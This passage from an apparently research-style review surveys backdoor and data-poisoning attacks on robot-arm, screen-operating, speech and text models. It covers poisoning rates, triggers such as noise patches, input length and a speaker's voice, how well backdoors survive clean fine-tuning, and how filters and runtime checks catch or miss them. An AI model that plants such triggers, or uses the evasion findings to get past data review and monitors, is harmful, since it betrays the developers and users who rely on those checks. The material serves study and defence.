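Results from real robot arms are fewer and less reliable. *State Backdoor* (2026), which uses the robot's own state as the trigger instead of a visible object, says earlier attacks on these models relied solely on synthetic data. *AttackVLA* is an exception, because its physical tests used hand-collected demonstrations.

Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of π0-fast for a Franka arm on data in which 4% of the demonstrations were poisoned. Without the trigger, the arm was meant to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was in the scene and the instruction contained the trigger phrase, one version was meant to throw a piece of fried chicken into a bin, and the other to put it on the plate. The attacks succeeded 50% of the time on average, and the arm completed 60% of normal tasks.

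For this attack, the physical success rate was about the same as in simulation, where the same model averaged 48.2%, although the researchers describe their physical results as lower than those in simulation. A simpler backdoor, which made the gripper open, did much worse on the real arm than in simulation. With a visual trigger, it worked 94% of the time on π0-fast in simulation but 20% on the arm, although the two tests used different triggers (a red dot and a blue cube).

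Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one π0.5 model for four tasks on a different arm, using 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations per task. In all four tasks, the attacker's goal was to make the arm pick up an extra blue cup and put it on a white plate. The model could therefore learn that goal from all eight poisoned demonstrations, out of 808 demonstrations in total. The arm received 20 commands a second, so eight demonstrations of ten seconds each would contain 1,600 steps.

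| User's task | Normal success, clean model | Normal success, backdoored model | Target completed with trigger | User's task disrupted with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 75% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Toy apple into bowl | 70% | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| Cup into tray | 70% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Apple into bowl, then bowl onto tray | 35% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| All four | 62.5% | 60% | 57.5% | 90% |

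Each rate for a single task comes from 20 trials. Over all 80 trials with the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times, the user's task 8 times, and neither 26 times. If the trials are independent, the true rate of completing the attacker's task is plausibly between about 47% and 68%.

The 90% disruption rate overstates the effect of the backdoor, because the same model failed 40% of normal tasks without the trigger. This is clearest in the two-part task, which the arm failed 70% of the time even without the trigger. The attacker's task was also shorter and easier for the arm than the one the user asked for.

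Both studies placed the trigger in the same kind of scene the model had trained on. Huang and colleagues did not test new rooms or arrangements, so their result with eight demonstrations is evidence that the attack is possible on a real arm, but much weaker evidence that it would work wherever someone used the robot.

### Agents that operate screens

Some vision-language models operate phones, websites and desktop programs by looking at a screenshot and producing an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. To do this, a model must learn to find the screen element that a description refers to. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the data that teaches this skill. They added a small patch of noise to some screenshots and gave the patch's position as the answer, whatever element the description named.

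The main experiments poisoned 6,551 examples, which was 10% of the 65,487 examples about finding elements and 6.5% of all the training data. With half as many poisoned examples, about 3,270, the attack still succeeded nearly 90% of the time when training changed the vision encoder. Each example is one screenshot with its answer, so these counts can be used without conversion. However, the backdoor only redirects individual clicks and does not have to carry out a sequence of actions.

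Ye and colleagues then built agents on the poisoned models. They fine-tuned some on clean phone or web tasks. In the others, GPT-4o decided what to click, and the poisoned model, without further training, found it on the screen. The table shows how often the patch diverted the action when the poisoning had affected all parts of the model.

| Test | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding elements, before building an agent | 94.1% | 94.8% |
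| Phone agents, after clean fine-tuning | 73–75% | 86–91% |
| Web agents, after clean fine-tuning | 91–94% | 97–98% |
| Web agent planned by GPT-4o | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Desktop agent planned by GPT-4o | 39.0% | 41.6% |

The lack of desktop screens in the poisoned data doesn't fully explain the low desktop results, because in the earlier test of finding elements, the patch diverted both models on at least 96% of desktop screenshots. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agent test used much larger images. The model shrinks large images before processing them, which also distorts the patch.

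The backdoor carried over less well when the poisoning had changed only the language model. With the smaller Qwen2-VL, the attack still succeeded 77.2% of the time at finding elements, but only 9% to 17% of the time in the phone agents. The attack was also weaker on LLaVA-NeXT, succeeding about 60% of the time. That model found the right element in only about 41% of clean tests, so it may have detected the patch but failed to locate it accurately.

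Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, attacked phone agents during a longer task. Their trigger has two parts, such as a request to download an app and a history that includes scrolling. When both are present, the agent runs one harmful command in the background, then continues the user's task. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on average at the standard poisoning rate of 10%. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at poisoning rates above 5%, but much less often at 0.1% and 1%.

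These rates are hard to convert into counts. Cheng and colleagues describe poisoning 10% of the steps that met the trigger's conditions. Taken literally, this would leave nine normal answers for every harmful one under the same trigger, and the model would mostly learn to behave normally. The high success rate suggests that the 10% refers to something else or that the researchers left the other matching steps out of the training data.

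Whether the poisoning rate counts steps or whole tasks matters more here than for robots, because only one step in a task has to change. One of the study's training sets, AndroidControl, has 13,593 recorded tasks and 74,714 screens, or about 5.5 screens per task. Poisoning 1% of the screens, with one per task, would affect 747 tasks, or 5.5% of them. A reviewer who checks whole tasks would therefore encounter a poisoned one more than 1% of the time, but would have to notice the single wrong step in it.

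Cheng and colleagues added a loss that separates triggered from clean inputs inside the model, but it was hardly necessary. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data also succeeded 99.9% of the time and got only slightly fewer actions right on normal tasks (74.4% instead of 76.4%). A fixed sentence at the start of the request also worked every time as a trigger, but the share of correct actions on normal tasks fell from 75.8% to 61.1%. The researchers attribute this drop to a conflict between learning the attack and learning the task. Since ordinary fine-tuning worked well with the two-part triggers, the way they constructed the poisoned data probably contributed to the drop.

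## Does the trigger survive further training, and can the poisoned examples be found?

Training a backdoored model again on clean data may remove the backdoor completely or barely weaken it. The success rate of the household-agent backdoor in BEAT fell to 0% after a little clean training, while a text backdoor triggered by input length still worked about 40% of the time. Poisoned examples are difficult to find because a reviewer has to recognise them, not just sample them. If 250 are hidden among 100,000 examples, a random check of 1,000 will probably include at least one. Automated defences have caught over 95% of poisoned examples or triggered inputs in some tests, though those tests often used simple triggers and high poisoning rates.

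### Why clean training can weaken a trigger it never shows

Clean data rarely contains the trigger, but training on it can still weaken the backdoor. The model uses many of the same parameters for clean and triggered inputs, so training that makes the attacker's answer less likely on clean inputs also makes it less likely on triggered ones. Each update can also disturb the parameters that detect the trigger, and nothing in the clean data corrects the damage. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting.

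The refusal probabilities from *ProjLens* can illustrate both effects. The probability on clean images was 13.3% before poisoning, and the first row of the table shows the probabilities afterwards. If refusal is treated as a yes-or-no choice, the trigger adds about 3.5 to its log-odds. The last three rows are hypothetical.

| State of the model | Refusal on clean images | Refusal on triggered images |
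|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | 50.9% | 97.1% |
| Clean rate restored, trigger's effect unchanged | 13.3% | 83% |
| Clean rate restored, trigger's effect halved | 13.3% | 47% |
| Clean rate restored, trigger's effect gone | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Restoring normal behaviour on clean inputs would therefore leave most of this backdoor in place. The last three models would also look identical in a test without the trigger.

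Clean data also corrects the model less as the attacker's answer becomes less likely on clean inputs. Once the probability of that answer on clean inputs is close to zero, any further weakening of the backdoor has to come from forgetting.

### How long different backdoors last

Zhan and colleagues report that a few clean fine-tuning steps reduced BEAT's attack success rate to 0%, in line with Ni and colleagues' earlier result for driving models. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting and to the backdoor's reliance on subtle visual cues. They do not report how often the retrained agents still reacted to the trigger. An agent that picked up the knife but failed to reach the sofa would count as a failed attack, so the backdoor could still have been partly active at 0%.

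The text backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining faded more slowly. The researchers trained Pythia until the trigger switched its output to German almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates (about 1.7 million passages, at 1,024 per update). The trigger's success rate fell gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. Because they compared only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

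In a related test, the backdoor's decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before. Training on clean text also quickly stopped the model from responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A short period of clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find before weakening it much.

Fine-tuning more thoroughly removed the backdoor that Souly and colleagues put in Llama. After they trained the poisoned model on 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

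Backdoors in speech models gave mixed results. In *You Are the Trigger*, researchers at Imperial College London used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker controls the training and teaches the model to replace that person's words with a fixed phrase but transcribe everyone else normally. In Whisper-medium, a backdoor trained with two minutes of real recordings plus synthetic speech activated on 90.2% of new recordings of one actor and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers.

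The researchers then fine-tuned backdoored models for two other actors on three clean datasets. VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament, and VoxCeleb contains recordings of celebrities.

| Model and target voice | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
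| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning in Qwen but not in Whisper. In Qwen, training on VoxPopuli lowered the average success rate from about 46% to 32%. The study lists the backdoor's failure to survive clean fine-tuning as a limitation without restricting this to Whisper. The reason the models differ is unclear, and two voices are too few to show whether some speakers make more persistent triggers.

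Only clean recordings of the target speaker removed the backdoor completely in all four cases. These recordings directly contradicted the backdoor by pairing the trigger with normal transcriptions. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose such examples, but may have some by chance. Ordinary household pictures will probably include a vase or a knife, but are unlikely to contain an attacker's arbitrary patch of noise. Common objects might therefore make less persistent triggers, although no study here tested this.

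*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger, so poisoned inputs need no unusual word or symbol. In one experiment, a text-only model revealed its hidden instructions when the input passed a length threshold. Before further training, it did so every time the input was at least a few tokens over the threshold. After the researchers fine-tuned it to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so the backdoor could not be detected from accuracy.

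Visual backdoors can be even more persistent. When the poisoning had affected all parts of the model, Ye and colleagues' patch still worked at least 73% of the time in phone and web agents after clean fine-tuning. The new training still required the agents to find elements on a screen, the skill the attacker had poisoned, so it may have preserved the parameters the backdoor used. But the backdoor that revealed hidden instructions also partly survived training on news classification, a very different task. The studies also differ in model size, learning rate and amount of clean training, so they don't show which kind of trigger is most persistent.

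Zhan and colleagues note that clean training can also take as much computing power as fine-tuning a full vision-language model, which is more than many users have. It adds little computation for a developer who was already going to fine-tune the model on trusted data.

### Training against the behaviour

A defender who can guess the attacker's goal may need far fewer clean examples. Souly and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo models that answered in German when triggered. They fine-tuned the models further on German questions with English answers. The examples didn't have to include the trigger, because they trained the model against the unwanted behaviour itself. Between 50 and 100 examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

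The experiment was meant to imitate safety training, in which a model learns to give harmless answers to harmful requests. This approach is harder to use when the attacker's goal is unknown or looks normal, as when a robot puts a cup on a plate. Backdoors may also survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models, as they did in earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues that Souly and colleagues cite.

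A developer can also add contradicting examples during fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues mixed in clean examples that were long enough to activate their backdoor but had correct answers. Increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut the success rate of a trigger that required one exact length from 96.9% to 78.1%. The rate for a trigger that accepted any length above a threshold fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%, probably because 100 examples covered little of its range. Clean data that lacks the trigger may strengthen the backdoor when mixed with poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues found that it can help the model learn exactly when to misbehave.

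### What a random check can find

Manual review of the training data usually means checking a sample. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random. Each has a 0.25% chance of being poisoned, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 92%

The sample will contain 2.5 poisoned examples on average, but the reviewer may not recognise them. The reviewer has no list of triggers, and real datasets contain many wrong answers and odd images, so a single unexplained refusal looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. To detect the backdoor, the reviewer has to notice the same signal repeatedly linked to the same behaviour, which requires at least two poisoned examples. The chance of drawing that many is only about 71%, and they may be hundreds of items apart.

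If a reviewer reads a sample of *n* examples from a dataset of *T* that contains *M* poisoned ones, and recognises each poisoned example they read with probability *d*, the chance of recognising at least one is about 1 − (1 − d·M/T)^n. The table assumes *n* = 1,000.

| Poisoned examples | Dataset size | Chance of seeing one | Chance of recognising one, d = 50% | Chance of recognising one, d = 10% |
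|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100,000 | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |

Larger datasets favour the attacker, because the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a text model barely rises with the size of the dataset. But the reviewer would have to read 10,000 of the million examples to have the same 92% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

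How easily a reviewer can spot a poisoned example depends on its trigger and its answer. A sentence that ends in gibberish is easy to spot, but a reviewer who reads only transcripts can't identify a voice trigger. Searching for strange words wouldn't reveal Wen and colleagues' poisoned examples, which were normal news articles of a certain length labeled with the wrong category. Only 90 of them were needed for the backdoor to reach an average success rate of 91.4%, although a model without the backdoor gave the attacker's chosen category 25% of the time.

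### Automated filters

Software can check every example instead of a sample, but it is hard to catch nearly all the poison without discarding too much clean data. On 19 poisoned multimodal datasets, *TraceGuard* (2026) caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average, and at least 90% on every dataset. It also removed 5.4% of the clean examples. Three other filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poisoned examples on average.

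Because the number of poisoned examples matters so much, it is useful to judge a filter by how many it leaves in the dataset. The next table applies the average detection rates to the same hypothetical dataset, with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000.

| Method | Poisoned examples removed | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 246 | 4 |
| Best of the other three filters | 117 | 133 |
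| Discarding 20% of the data at random | 50 | 200 |

Four examples are far fewer than any experiment here needed for a reliable trigger, while 133 would be enough for several text backdoors. Random discarding, a baseline in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), leaves the poisoning rate unchanged on average and removes only a fifth of the poisoned examples.

TraceGuard would also remove about 5,400 clean examples from this dataset, or 22 for every poisoned example it removes. Losing 5% of a large dataset may do little harm, unless the lost examples are mostly of one unusual kind. But the removal of an example would be weak evidence of an attack, because 96% of the removed examples would be clean. The calculation also assumes that the filter works as well at a poisoning rate of 0.25% as it did on the test datasets.

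Most datasets probably contain no poison, so filters also need testing on entirely clean data. *GradSentry* (2026) ran this test on its filter for text data, which kept most of the clean examples. It also warns that methods based on clustering may still put some examples in a suspicious group when none are poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) found that two older text filters had such high false alarm rates that models trained on the remaining data performed noticeably worse.

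### Testing and repairing the finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. If the attacker controlled the training, as in BEAT, a defender had no chance to filter the data.

Zhan and colleagues tried to detect BEAT's backdoor by clustering the model's internal activations. They simplified the final-layer vectors from which the model predicts its next token and had an algorithm divide them into two groups, hoping one would contain the attacker's actions. The method caught 45% of those actions and wrongly flagged 35% of normal ones. Flagging 35% of all actions at random would have caught 35% of the attacks, so clustering was only slightly better than chance. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions were malicious, the method would catch four or five and raise nearly 350 false alarms.

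Instructing the agent not to perform harmful actions lowered the attack success rate only from 77.9% to 64.7%. The agent may not have treated putting a knife on a sofa as harmful. The researchers did not test blurring the camera image, but they expect it would make ordinary tasks harder too.

Tests on clean inputs can reveal a backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger, if they cover enough kinds of input. In *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoored Qwen2.5-Omni 3B produced the attacker's phrase on 0.3% of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings used in its training, but on 26.1% of those from FLEURS, which it had not trained on. The backdoored Whisper never produced the phrase on clean recordings from either set, so the same check would have missed its backdoor.

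Defences that look for suspicious content missed the length trigger or detected it by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a filter that deletes improbable words from the input. Its most aggressive setting lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. A scanner that searches for the attacker's target output found nothing. Another test, which mixes other text into the input, worked only when the added text took the input past the length threshold. The researchers note that a defender who suspected length could find the trigger by comparing similar inputs of different lengths.

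Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger and then repair the model. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It first looks for a single small change that misleads the model on many different images. In a backdoored model, such changes tend to push images towards the attacker's target, which reveals the target. It then reconstructs an approximate trigger and retrains only the neurons that respond to it.

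InverTune reduced the success rate of BadCLIP, the strongest attack it was tested against, from 98.36% to 0.49%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points, and the repair needed a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods used. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so a developer could repair the encoder before building on it. Repairing the encoder would not remove a backdoor from the projection layer or the language model, and the attacks in *BackdoorVLM* mostly changed those parts and left the encoder frozen.

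### Checking inputs during use

A runtime check examines each input as it arrives and doesn't require retraining the model. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (AAAI 2026), use the fact that a backdoored model's answer depends less on the question when the image contains a trigger. Their method replaces the words of the question with random ones and runs the model again. Without a trigger, the answer should change and become less certain. The method flags the input only if the model repeats part of its earlier answer and remains about as confident.

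The tests used patches and blended patterns as triggers on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The attacks worked 91% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 0.3% with it. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed, which implies few false alarms. Three methods that instead try to clean the image left attack success rates between 69% and almost 100%, and lowered accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

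With 1% of the data poisoned, 4.8% of patch attacks and 1.7% of blended attacks on LLaVA succeeded despite the defence. Rong and colleagues don't give the success rates without the defence at that level, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The main drawback is an extra run of the model for every question. The confidence measure also requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The main tests used one fixed answer for every triggered image, so they show little about backdoors whose output depends on the question.

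*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar shift in attention inside the model. When half the training data was poisoned, its method, CleanSight, caught every triggered input from three attacks and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of clean inputs. When 1% was poisoned, it still caught 97% of triggered inputs. At 0.1%, none of the three backdoors tested had formed.

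False alarms are a larger problem in deployment than in a balanced test. At a 4% false alarm rate, a service that handles a million clean questions a day would flag 40,000 of them. It could refuse to answer those, which would annoy users, or run a slower second check on them.

In speech systems, changing the speaker's voice before the audio reaches the model can block a voice trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, altering the voice slightly reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 3% and 13%, and regenerating the speech in a different voice reduced it to at most 0.6%. *You Are the Trigger* and Rong and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to their defences. Some of these attacks regained most of their success, so these results may not hold against an attacker who expects the defence.
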